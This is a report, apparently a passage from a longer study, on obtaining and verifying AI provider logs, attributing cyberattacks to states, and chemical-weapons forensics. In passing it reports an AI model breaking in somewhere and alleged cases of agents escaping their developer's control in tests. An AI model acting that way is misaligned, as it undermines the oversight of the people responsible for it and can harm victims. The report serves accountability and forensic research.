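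| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours |

In 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. Its rules for the most capable general-purpose models already apply, but they require records of incidents, not of every request. A voluntary EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and asks them to keep incident records for at least five years.

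No rule now in force requires a provider to keep its customers' prompts and answers. A provider can therefore lawfully delete the relevant logs before anyone suspects an incident, and some customers pay for zero data retention. A six-month retention period may also be too short. Anthropic found a break-in by one of its models in August 2026, about seven months after it happened.

SB 53 covers a narrow set of incidents. For example, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The law also exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, so a victim may never see them.

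### A reluctant developer under a court's power

A developer that is reluctant to cooperate holds the same records as a willing one and has more reason to destroy them. But in the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and a judge can punish it if it doesn't.

California is now testing how much a government can learn this way. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on November 16. In the complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests but had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity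 failures* (2026).

If those figures are right, the public knew about only a third of the incidents. The figures are still allegations, and the two counts may define an incident differently. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

If the case goes ahead, the state can use discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Wijk and colleagues had to agree their questions with OpenAI, but the state would only need to persuade a judge that its questions were relevant. This could uncover the original alerts, staff messages and transcripts. But OpenAI can ask the judge to keep trade secrets confidential, and a settlement could end the case before anything becomes public. The state's claims concern OpenAI's safety practices and what it told the public about them, so the case would do little to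 identify criminals who misused its models.

Federal regulators may seek similar records. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission is likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

Foreign investigators usually obtain an American company's records through mutual legal assistance, in which their government asks the United States to collect the evidence under US law. This often takes many months. A US statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1782, also lets a foreign court, or a party to a foreign case, ask an American judge to order a company to produce documents. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let their police send orders for some data directly to American providers.

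An EU regulation that took effect on August 18, 2026 lets authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to produce electronic evidence within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The regulation was not written with AI in mind, and it is unclear how many AI services it covers.

### A developer in a hostile state

When a developer is in a hostile state, its government can help it destroy or invent records, or stop it from sharing genuine ones. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official permission. A Chinese developer would therefore need its government's approval to clear its name with its logs.

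Foreign investigators can ask a government for legal assistance, but one that ordered the attack is unlikely to help. They may do better with records held outside the country by a cloud company, payment firm or foreign subsidiary. The European Commission can also demand documents from any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine is a serious threat mainly to companies with European customers.

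The UN Convention against Cybercrime is meant to make such requests easier. It will let member states ask each other to preserve and hand over electronic evidence of serious crimes. In *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, Anjum and Abdalla (2026) argue that the convention's technology-neutral wording already covers crimes committed with AI.

But the convention is not yet in force. It will take effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. On December 4, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reported that 96 countries had signed the convention but only three had ratified it. The United States has not signed.

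The convention's three current members are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, according to *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty register, Verdragenbank. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have signed but not ratified. Even after ratifying, a country could refuse a request that it thought would harm its sovereignty or security. All three members have also rejected the clause that lets the International Court of Justice settle disputes under the convention.

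Easier access to logs also has dangers, because people tell AI models a great deal about themselves. Some governments already want a supplementary protocol. Anjum and Abdalla report that China's proposal would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI, while Russia's covers "extremism" and would add surveillance powers. A government could cite offences like these to request the prompts of a critic living abroad. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint.

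No international body has a standing power to compel a company or a state to hand over AI records. The International Court of Justice can ask a state for documents during a case, but if the state refuses, the court's statute provides only that it take formal note of the refusal. The UN Security Council could issue a binding order, but China, Russia and the United States can each veto one. The European Commission comes closest to having such a power, but only within the EU market.

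### An open-weight model with no provider

An operator who runs an open-weight model on private hardware holds the only log of the run, if there is one, and can delete or rewrite it. The developer may have training records and safety tests that help explain a failure, but nothing about that run. The site that distributed the weights may have download records, but for a popular model these could cover millions of people, and the operator may have got a copy elsewhere.

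Investigators can seize the computer if they know where it is and can get a warrant. If the operator rented it from a cloud company, investigators can demand the company's billing and connection records through the same channels they use for any other crime.

### What a hash commitment proves

Once investigators have a suspect's log, they need a way to tell whether the suspect altered it. A company can help by publishing a hash of the log before anyone knows about an incident. The hash is called a commitment because the company can't later change the log and still have it match the hash.

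Suppose a provider publishes a hash every midnight, and Monday's log should contain these three requests:

| Time | Account | Request |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A | Translate a letter |
| 09:05 | B | Write code to break into a server |
| 09:10 | C | Suggest a recipe |

On Friday, the police ask for the log. If an employee deleted the 09:05 entry on Thursday, the remaining two entries will not match Monday's hash, and the police will know that somebody changed the log.

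But if the employee deleted the entry at noon on Monday, the provider will have published a hash of the two remaining entries, and the log that the police receive will match it. The hash would also match if the software had recorded account D instead of B by mistake, or if an employee had done so on purpose. A match proves that the log has not changed since midnight on Monday, but not that it was complete or accurate then.

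Publishing a hash every minute would leave less time for tampering, but it would not stop a provider from keeping a request out of the log. To find a missing entry, investigators need another record of the same events, such as billing records or the victim's own records. For example, if the provider billed for three requests but the log contains only two, the log is missing an entry.

### Append-only logs and outside copies

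A provider usually can't give the police a whole day's log, because it contains other customers' private requests. An append-only log can solve this problem. The provider can add entries to it but can't change old ones unnoticed. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, which the provider publishes. To prove that one entry was among a million, the provider reveals only that entry and 20 hashes, which total about 640 bytes. It can also prove that today's log contains every entry from yesterday's. Web browsers already use this design to check website certificates.

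The provider should add a random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a short request, hash the guess and see whether it matches.

A dishonest provider could prepare two versions of a log, commit to a hash of each, and show each investigator whichever version suits it. Everyone therefore has to see the same hash, which is a good reason for someone other than the provider to keep it. Storing one 32-byte hash per minute takes only about 17 megabytes a year.

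An outside auditor who received hashes of a company's log every minute, and sometimes compared the log with billing records, could later testify that the company had not rewritten it. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31. But the commitments are voluntary, and the companies will choose and pay the auditors. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so it is too early to say whether auditors will have access to logs.

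### Hardware attestation

Some chips can sign a statement about the software they are running. When the machine starts, it calculates a hash of the program, and the chip signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer installed. If the program also hashes the weights it loads and signs each answer, an investigator can check that a particular model produced a particular answer on a genuine chip.

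This would be excellent evidence, but only about machines that use the system. A company could run its incriminating work on other machines, and the signature doesn't show who sent the request. The suspect also has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted signing keys from current Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can sign false statements, so attestation is more convincing if an independent company controls access to the machines.

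### Re-running a sample

Investigators can also check a log by running the claimed model again. A full replay is unreliable because one small difference can change everything after it. Newer methods avoid this by giving the model the recorded text and checking whether it could plausibly have produced each part given the text before it.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a compact record of the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. A checker later runs the model on the same text and compares the values. When the model and prompt were unchanged, at most 28 of the 128 values differed substantially in size, even across different chips and software. At least 67 differed when the prompt was altered, and at least 125 when the model was different. The check allowed up to 38 differing values, so it produced no false alarms or misses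 in these tests.

The main hardware tests used only 400 prompts per model, so the true error rate could still be almost 1%. The method uses few resources, though. Each record takes 258 bytes, so a provider generating a trillion tokens a day would need about 8 terabytes to store them. By comparison, Ong and colleagues calculate that an earlier method would take about 23 days to generate a full cryptographic proof for a 2,000-token answer.

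A TOPLOC record can't show that a model wrote a text, which is a serious weakness for attribution. The model produces much the same values when it is only reading the text. Ong and colleagues also expect small changes to a prompt, or light retraining, to be much harder to detect.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, check the choice of tokens instead. The software that picks a token typically adds a random number to each token's score and takes the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a checker who knows the seed can recalculate the totals and compare the recorded token with the one that should have won:

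δ = (ℓᵥ + T × gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T × g꜀)

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the random number and T is the temperature. The token v wins in the checker's calculation, and c is the token in the log. If they are the same, δ is zero. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the others usually had small differences.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the method could tell a model from a heavily compressed version of itself. With false alarms limited to 1%, it did so almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, and for one model the method could not reliably detect a slight change in temperature when the honest runs came from several types of chip. Recognising an entirely different model should be easier than detecting any of these changes. Running a model costs a few dollars per million tokens, so checking 10,000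 tokens would cost a few cents.

A suspect who forges a long text could not realistically find a seed that produces it. If the model gave each token in a 300-token text a 50% chance, only about one seed in 2³⁰⁰ would work.

The checker needs the weights, the seed and the exact procedure for picking tokens, so providers have to save the seeds. If the model is closed, the checker must either work on the developer's premises or trust the developer to do the check. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that providers can update a model without telling anyone, and they list proving which version was running as an unsolved problem. Publishing a hash of each version's weights would let the checker confirm that the developer had supplied the right version.

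Even a perfect match shows only that the model would produce the logged text from the logged prompt and seed. The provider could have generated the text after the incident and added it to the log. Investigators can rule that out if the entry also matches a hash that someone outside the provider received before the incident.

### What a refusal shows

A company's refusal to open its records is evidence against it only to the extent that a guilty company would be more likely to refuse than an innocent one. Innocent companies have many reasons to refuse, such as customers' privacy, trade secrets, pending lawsuits and, in China, legal restrictions.

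Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that a developer was responsible, and they ask for all its logs. If a responsible developer would refuse 90% of the time and an innocent one 60%, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability that the developer was responsible to only 27%.

Suppose the investigators instead ask only that an independent inspector visit the company, check whether its log for one hour contains a particular text, and report yes or no. An innocent company might refuse this 10% of the time. If a guilty one would still refuse 90% of the time, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability of guilt to 69%. These figures are invented, but they show why investigators should make requests that an innocent company could easily accept.

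Courts are cautious about drawing conclusions from a refusal to produce records. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, Britain refused to give the International Court of Justice certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal. But the court also let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence about the mines its ships had struck in Albanian waters, because Britain could hardly get direct proof from territory that Albania controlled. That evidence still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. A victim whose evidence is on servers in a hostile state could make a similar argument.

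Destroying records is usually worse than withholding them, but how much worse depends on why they were destroyed. US federal courts can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion after 30 days would not normally qualify. If a company suspended routine deletion for records from every day except the day of the attack, a jury could reasonably infer that it meant to keep that day's records from the other side.

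## Attribution of cyberattacks to states

Many of the methods for tracing AI misuse to a government come from hacking investigations. Egloff notes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that investigators have attributed much of the significant hacking activity, although the work remains slow.

### How analysts build a case

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three layers. Technical analysts study how the intruders got in and what they left behind. Operational analysts combine those findings with other intelligence and the political context, and develop competing explanations. At the strategic level, senior analysts and officials test these explanations and judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one layer to the next, because log files may show how an intruder entered a network but rarely why.

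Evidence from outside the network therefore matters most for the later questions. In 1998, US investigators discovered that foreign spies had been breaking into the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. The investigators added intercepted communications and human sources to the computer evidence, and checked old aerial and satellite images to see whether suspected buildings had recently acquired communications equipment. The combined evidence let them attribute the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

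Sometimes one person's carelessness connects hackers to an organisation. In 2014, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration data to link the online name "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping. Details in pictures from the "office" folder of Chen's online photo album then led the researcher to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit. Rid and Buchanan found this convincing, but they report that security companies disagree about the value of such research into individuals.

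### Why habits identify a group

Hackers reuse code and servers because replacing them takes time and money. Analysts group intrusions that share unusual features and name the group, often long before they know who was responsible. If five intrusions used the same private server and an operator exposed a real internet address in one of them, that mistake could help identify the people behind all five. Wrongly linking one intrusion to others can also lead analysts to blame the wrong people for them, and security companies do not always agree on which intrusions belong together.

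A feature shared by two attacks is strong evidence of a common source only if few other people could have it, so a tool that anyone can download shows very little. Researchers were reasonably certain that whoever wrote Stuxnet also wrote Duqu, a spying program, because the two shared important code that was not widely available.

An attacker's working hours and language can also help identify the state responsible. According to a US indictment of five Chinese officers, the hackers' servers followed Shanghai business hours and were off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. The Careto malware contained Spanish slang that a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use. Rid and Buchanan acknowledge that both kinds of clue are easy to fake. They consider mistakes more revealing, and found that most of the convincing public evidence existed because an operator made a mistake or didn't think about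 forensics.

### Sony Pictures

In November 2014, hackers stole confidential data from Sony Pictures and wrecked thousands of its computers. The studio was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader. The FBI accused North Korea of the attack on December 19, less than four weeks after the destruction began (DW, *FBI formally accuses N. Korea of hacking Sony*, 2014).

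In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*, the FBI gave three reasons for attributing the attack on Sony to North Korea. The malware resembled earlier North Korean malware, it contained internet addresses that had communicated with known North Korean infrastructure, and the tools resembled those used in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media. All three reasons depend on earlier attributions being right. The FBI said it was withholding other evidence to protect its sources and methods.

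In *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?*, Schneier (2014) called the published evidence circumstantial and easy to fake. He pointed out that the hackers made threats about the film only after the media suggested a connection. But he allowed that the US government might have secret evidence, such as intercepted calls.

The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Tracking the hacker trail from North Korea to Sony*, a reprint of a January 2015 New York Times story, reports that the NSA had broken into North Korean networks in 2010. Anonymous officials and experts said evidence from this operation was critical in persuading President Obama to accuse North Korea of the attack on Sony. The FBI's director also said that the hackers had sometimes failed to hide their connections, exposing IP addresses that only North Koreans used.

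The public got much more evidence in September 2018, when US prosecutors unsealed charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. TechTarget's *Lazarus Group hacker charged in Wannacry Sony attacks* reports that investigators had sent foreign countries about 85 formal requests for evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks* says the hackers used some of the same accounts and aliases against Sony and, later, US defence contractors, and sometimes connected to these accounts from North Korean addresses. The malware in both cases contained the same distinctive table of data.

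Schneier was right that the evidence published in 2014 did not prove that North Korea was responsible, but later evidence makes his alternatives, such as hackers with no link to the country, much less likely. No court has yet tested the charges. The United States imposed sanctions within weeks of the attack, more than three years before outsiders could examine most of this evidence.

### Olympic Destroyer

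On February 9, 2018, malware disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website went down, so visitors could not print their tickets. Within days, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, research teams had found features in the malware that they associated with Chinese, Russian and North Korean hackers.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research team, showed that some of these links were weak. The malware shared 18.5% of its code with a tool used by APT3, a group that researchers link to China, but that tool was based on Mimikatz, a password-stealing program anyone can download. The malware also erased large files in the same unusual way as malware from the North Korean group Lazarus, but a security company had already published that method, so anyone could have copied it.

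A stronger clue to North Korea was in the file's "Rich header", where Microsoft's software records the tools used to build a program. SecurityWeek reports that the header exactly matched one in Lazarus malware and appeared in no other file in the database of the Russian security company Kaspersky. An investigator who measured the false positive rate on that database would have found it to be zero, but this would have been misleading because the database contained files whose developers had no reason to forge the header.

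Kaspersky found that the header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft tool from 1998, but the program contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. Somebody must therefore have copied the header from Lazarus. Kaspersky also found another version of the malware with what looked like a genuine header, apparently built less than two hours after the attack on the Pyeongchang hotels. The attackers were probably in a hurry and forgot to forge the header.

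Kaspersky's analysts wrote that the match had seemed "too good to be true" from the beginning. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*, however, says that the company's researchers first concluded that Lazarus was responsible, and changed their minds after finding inconsistencies at a site in South Korea. Those inconsistencies prompted them to check the header by hand.

Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence against North Korea but did not identify the real attacker. In October 2020, the United States charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in an indictment that also covers NotPetya. Two of them were accused of building parts of Olympic Destroyer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* acknowledges help from four technology companies, British intelligence and the authorities of several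 other countries. These charges are also untested, but they are much more specific than a resemblance between two pieces of malware.

### China's accusations against the United States

China also attributes cyberattacks to foreign governments. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people who they said had attacked the Asian Winter Games for the NSA. The police did not explain how they had obtained the names (Bodeen, 2025, *China says it’s pursuing 3 alleged U.S. operatives for carrying out cyberattacks*).

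*Police hunt three NSA agents over cyberattacks* (Cui, 2025) gives the Chinese account in more detail. Police said the NSA had used front organisations to buy internet addresses in various countries and had anonymously rented servers in Europe and Asia. They also implicated two American universities. But the article includes no malware samples, server addresses or other technical details that an outsider could check.

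Global Times (2025) reports that 63.24% of the traced attacks on the Games came from the United States. This is weak evidence of US government involvement, because hackers anywhere can rent or hijack American servers. The figure also fits poorly with the police account that an agency hid behind servers in Europe and Asia, since attacks routed that way would add little to the American share.

The founder of 360 Security Technology, a Chinese company that took part in the investigation, said that AI had clearly generated some of the attack code. Even if that is true, it is weak evidence of NSA involvement, because by 2025 criminals and hobbyists were also using AI to write code.

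The accusation is not implausible, because the New York Times story about Sony reported that the NSA had broken into Chinese networks to reach North Korea. But this does not show that the NSA attacked the Games.

The lack of published evidence fits a pattern. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *China's Cyber Revenge*, the American security company SentinelOne found that Chinese reports relied on old leaked US documents until 2023, and that China then made accusations in state media without technical evidence. SentinelOne may be biased as an American company, but readers can check whether the Chinese reports contain technical evidence. China did publish a technical report in October 2025, when it accused the NSA of hacking its National Time Service Center, and the report compared the malware with known NSA tools. That is better evidence than the Harbin police gave, but some NSA tools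 leaked in 2017, so others could have copied them.

American officials have also made accusations without showing their evidence. In 2012, the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described a destructive attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco and soon afterwards mentioned Iran's hacking, but presented no evidence connecting the two. The US indictment of five Chinese military officers also contained few forensic details, but outsiders could examine a more detailed report on their unit that the security company Mandiant had already published.

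### From a group to a state

Showing that a government is responsible for a cyberattack takes more than identifying the hackers. The main legal reference is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as its army and intelligence services. Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their orders. If the US charges over Olympic Destroyer are correct, attributing the attack to Russia is straightforward because the hackers were GRU officers.

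For private hackers, Article 8 requires evidence that they acted on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a high standard in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels, but the court did not hold it responsible for their abuses, because Nicaragua had not shown that the US had effective control of the operations in which they took place. Similarly, proof that a government funds a hacking company would not be enough to attribute a particular attack to it.

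The Sony case shows why a hacker's employer matters. In 2018, US prosecutors said Park worked for a front company affiliated with Lab 110, part of North Korean military intelligence. To hold North Korea responsible, a lawyer would have had to show that the company was really part of the state or had acted on its instructions. In a 2021 indictment, prosecutors instead said Park and two other men belonged to military intelligence units (U.S. Secret Service, *3 North Korean Military Hackers Indicted*, 2021). If they can prove that, the connection to the state is much easier to establish.

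Many public statements about AI misuse do not meet these tests. Anthropic's phrase "state-nexus" is not a legal category. US agencies attributed "awareness" of distillation to the Chinese government, but awareness would not satisfy Article 8.

AI agents could make it harder to decide whether a state is responsible for a cyberattack. If a military unit's agent attacked a target that nobody had chosen, the state would probably still be responsible, because the unit is one of its organs. If a contractor's agent did the same, it would be much less clear that the attack fell within the state's instructions.

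### What accusers owe the public

In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed that accusations against states "should be substantiated". The group added that an attack's apparent origin in a country may not be enough to blame its government. The 63.24% figure from Harbin is evidence of apparent origin.

The norm is not legally binding, and it does not specify how much evidence an accuser needs or who should see it. A government can therefore support the norm and still accuse another state without publishing its evidence. The United States and Britain maintain that international law does not require them to publish theirs.

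### Proposals for an international body

In 2016, Microsoft proposed a body of experts from governments, companies and universities that would examine major attacks and publish its findings after peer review. The company compared this body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In a 2017 study sponsored by Microsoft, RAND recommended a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of technical and policy experts. It would exclude government representatives to make its findings more credible.

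No international body has a mandate to decide which state carried out a cyberattack. Creating one with real powers would require the agreement of states that might later be accused. In 2025, UN members agreed to set up a permanent forum on cyber security, but it works by consensus and has no power to investigate attacks.

Governments that are good at attribution have their own objections to an international attribution panel. EU governments describe attribution as a sovereign political decision. The United States could hardly have shown such a panel its access to North Korean networks without risking losing it. A government may also prefer to stay silent about an attack, and an independent finding could put it under pressure to respond.

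Leaving governments out of an independent attribution body, as RAND suggested, would avoid some of these problems but also exclude much of the best evidence. Rid and Buchanan argue that only states can gather enough intelligence to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. An independent body could still be useful for checking published evidence. Kaspersky, for example, did not need secret intelligence to show that the Olympic Destroyer header was forged.

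### What AI changes

Analysts have often narrowed the list of suspects by considering how much skill an attack required. Stuxnet's developers needed detailed information about Iran's centrifuges and probably needed similar machines for testing, so Rid and Buchanan thought no private group and few governments could have been responsible.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that an attacker's sophistication no longer reliably indicated who was behind an operation. A hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator had each used AI to attack many victims. The company said each campaign would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Attackers can also download ready-made agent software, such as PentAGI, that automates much of the work.

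These cases undermine the argument that only a state could have carried out a complex network break-in. The argument is still reasonable when an attack requires something a model can't supply, such as a centrifuge or a spy inside the plant. Even before AI, the skill shown in an attack was an unreliable clue to who was behind it. In the Sony case, Schneier thought the hack was too ordinary to suggest a government, while many other experts thought it was too sophisticated for North Korea to have managed alone.

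AI affects other clues in different ways:

| Clue | How AI may weaken it | What investigators may still find |
|---|---|---|
| Reused code | Agents can rewrite tools for each attack | Prompts, API keys and settings left in the code |
| Language | Models write fluently in many languages | The language of the operator's prompts |
| Working hours | Agents can work day and night | The times when a person gives instructions |
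| Reused servers | Agents can set up and replace servers quickly | Payment and account records at the hosting company |
| Choice of targets | Little direct effect | The same political or financial motives |

AI could also make unrelated groups look connected. Two gangs that use the same model and agent software may produce similar code and make similar choices. An analyst who did not know they shared these tools might treat them as one group and apply evidence about one gang to the other.

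Attackers still make mistakes when AI automates most of an attack. One suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters used an automated system to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys, but exposed a server address, several Telegram access codes and a proxy password inside a victim's network. Such mistakes could link the operator's attacks to one another, as reused servers did before AI.

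The most useful new evidence is often the operator's conversation with the model, if the provider has kept it. It can reveal the operator's aims and employer, which investigators of older attacks could seldom learn without an informant or an intercepted message. A model's name in the malware, as in LAMEHUG, is much less useful for identifying a state.

False flags will probably become easier, because AI reduces the expertise needed to imitate another group's code or language. The Olympic Destroyer forgery failed because the attackers changed one record without making the rest of the program match. Other forgers may be more careful, so investigators should give more weight to records that the attacker could not alter, such as a cloud company's connection logs.

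## Chemical signatures compared with the traces of AI models

Investigators of a chemical attack can often test physical residue of the weapon, which investigators of hacking never have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, has used such residue to link attacks in Syria to a government stockpile.

### How a sample carries its history

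No chemical product is completely pure. A batch of nerve agent also contains leftover precursors (the chemicals used to make it), reaction by-products, and traces of solvents or containers. In one sulfur mustard sample described in OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), each impurity gave a signal less than 1% as strong as the mustard's, and only some were informative. Chemists call the informative features chemical attribution signatures and use them to investigate whether two samples share a source, whether a product came from a particular precursor, and which production route its maker used.

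Isotope ratios can also help link a chemical to its raw materials. Isotopes are forms of an element with different masses, and their proportions vary between raw materials. Reactions change these proportions only slightly, so a product largely keeps the ratios of its precursors. Moran, Fraga and Nims (2018), in *Stable-Carbon Isotope Ratios for Sourcing the Nerve-Agent Precursor Methylphosphonic Dichloride*, suggest that their samples inherited their carbon ratios from the methanol used to make them. They also found that the ratio did not measurably change when the precursor broke down into a more stable compound. An investigator who arrives late might therefore still be able to measure the ratio after many of the impurities have gone. Phosphorus and fluorine, both in sarin, can't be used this way because each has only one stable isotope.

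### Laboratory tests

In *Impurity Profiling to Match a Nerve Agent to Its Precursor Source* (2011), Fraga and colleagues made six batches of sarin and its immediate precursor from two commercial stocks of an earlier precursor. They matched the batches to the right stocks out of five candidates using only the impurities. Between 57% and 88% of a stock's impurities survived synthesis, decontamination and sample preparation.

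In *Tracing Russian VX to its synthetic routes by multivariate statistics* (2018), Höjer Holmgren and colleagues identified signatures of six production routes for Russian VX, a nerve agent related to VX. A companion study, *Forensic attribution profiling of Russian VX in food using liquid chromatography-mass spectrometry*, added the agent to seven foods, including orange juice and hot dogs. A model built from 118 such samples assigned 94% of the test samples to the right route.

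*Route Determination of Sulfur Mustard Using Nontargeted Chemical Attribution Signature Screening* (Höjer Holmgren, Mörén and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 routes for producing sulfur mustard. Its models correctly identified the final production step in all nine test samples from two-step routes, but were less accurate on the step before it. With only nine samples, the true error rate for the final step could still be as high as about 28%.

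These methods, like tests that try to name the AI model behind a text, can match a sample to the wrong source when the true source is missing from the reference data. In *Organic Chemical Attribution Signatures for the Sourcing of a Mustard Agent*, Fraga, Bronk and colleagues (2016) distinguished seven stocks of chloroform with an error rate of 2.4%. When they left two of the stocks out of the classification model, it matched every sample from those two to a wrong stock instead of returning "no class".

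### Designated laboratories and sealed samples

The OPCW designates laboratories through regular proficiency tests and has two of them analyse each sample independently. For example, *Fatal sarin poisoning in Syria 2013* describes how the OPCW sent tissue from a dead woman to one laboratory in Germany and another in the Netherlands.

The OPCW (2020) explains the procedure in its report on attacks in the Syrian town of Ltamenah. The OPCW laboratory checks the codes and seals, splits each sample, and packs the parts with control samples, some of which contain a known chemical. The designated laboratories check the seals again and document each step. The controls can reveal whether a laboratory misses a chemical or reports one that isn't there.

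The weak point is the time before the OPCW receives a sample. The OPCW could not safely visit Ltamenah and received one bomb fragment almost 11 months after the attack. Investigators used videos, documents and interviews to reconstruct what had happened to the fragment. They set aside a second fragment, partly because they could not fully establish its chain of custody.

Proficiency tests mainly measure whether a laboratory can identify a chemical, which is easier than finding its source. The OPCW once added an optional forensic sample to the tests, but few laboratories took part. A more ambitious exercise, Icarus, began in 2024. Fourteen laboratories are trying to match 19 unknown samples of a harmless substitute for a nerve agent and its precursors. The organisers keep the answers from the analysts.

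### Khan Shaykhun

On April 4, 2017, sarin killed about 100 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in Syria. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (2017) had to determine who was responsible.

The OPCW had kept samples of DF, a sarin precursor, when it removed Syria's declared stockpile in 2014. A designated laboratory found an unusual impurity, phosphorus hexafluoride, in all five DF samples it tested and in samples from the town. The town samples also contained two groups of compounds that form when the DF contains another impurity. The laboratory found that impurity in two of the five stockpile samples.

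The laboratory then investigated how the phosphorus hexafluoride had formed. It forms when the DF's maker uses a particular corrosive gas, but not when the maker uses a common alternative or stores the DF for a long time. The gas is difficult to handle, which suggested that the DF was made in a chemical plant. The Mechanism concluded that the DF had very likely come from Syria's stockpile, but stressed that this did not show who had used the sarin.

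The Mechanism relied on other evidence to identify the user. Syrian aircraft were near the town at the time, and experts thought a heavy object falling at high speed had made the crater. A filler cap found in the crater matched Syrian chemical bombs, though the lack of a chain of custody weakened this evidence. The Mechanism said it was confident that Syria was responsible.

Syria did not dispute the presence of sarin. It argued that somebody had faked an air strike by blowing up a 25-litre container of sarin on the ground with up to 10 kilograms of explosive. The Mechanism's experts replied that such an explosion would have done more damage, especially to a metal cabinet a few metres away. They also thought that a piece of metal in the crater was too large and too deeply buried to fit this account.

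Russia disputed the chemical evidence at the UN Security Council's *8090th meeting* (2017). It argued that the impurities were not unique to Syria and that someone could have followed the Syrian recipe elsewhere to incriminate the government. Britain replied that the signature was unique and asked how hard it would be to recreate.

Britain's claim went further than the evidence. The Mechanism said only that the markers were "believed to be unique", and it reported no comparison with DF from other countries. Even if a laboratory had tested 30 unrelated stocks and found no markers, up to about 10% of such stocks could still contain them. But Russia's alternative explanation required someone with the recipe, a suitable plant and a way to stage the crater, and the Mechanism found no evidence of staging.

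Russia also pointed out that 57 of 247 patient records gave admission times before the attack. The Mechanism suggested that poor record-keeping in the chaos might explain this, but did not investigate. It should have investigated, although the discrepancy does not explain the impurities.

The Security Council did not renew the Mechanism's mandate that November. OPCW members voted in June 2018 to create a new investigation team. Al-Bab (2020) notes that Russia could not veto this. The team found a similar chemical profile in sarin from attacks on Ltamenah on March 24 and 30, 2017. Syria refused to recognise the team or give its coordinator a visa.

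The same team also used chemical evidence to judge it extremely unlikely that sulfur mustard from a 2015 attack in Marea had come from the Syrian government's stockpile. The mustard from the attack contained impurities from an improvised production route, while the government's had the profile of a different route.

### Douma and Salisbury

Chemistry was less useful in Douma, where an attack on April 7, 2018 killed 43 people. The OPCW team concluded in January 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on apartment buildings. It considered 70 samples, statements from 66 witnesses, satellite images, and simulations of how the cylinders fell and the gas spread. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, so finding it did little to identify the attacker.

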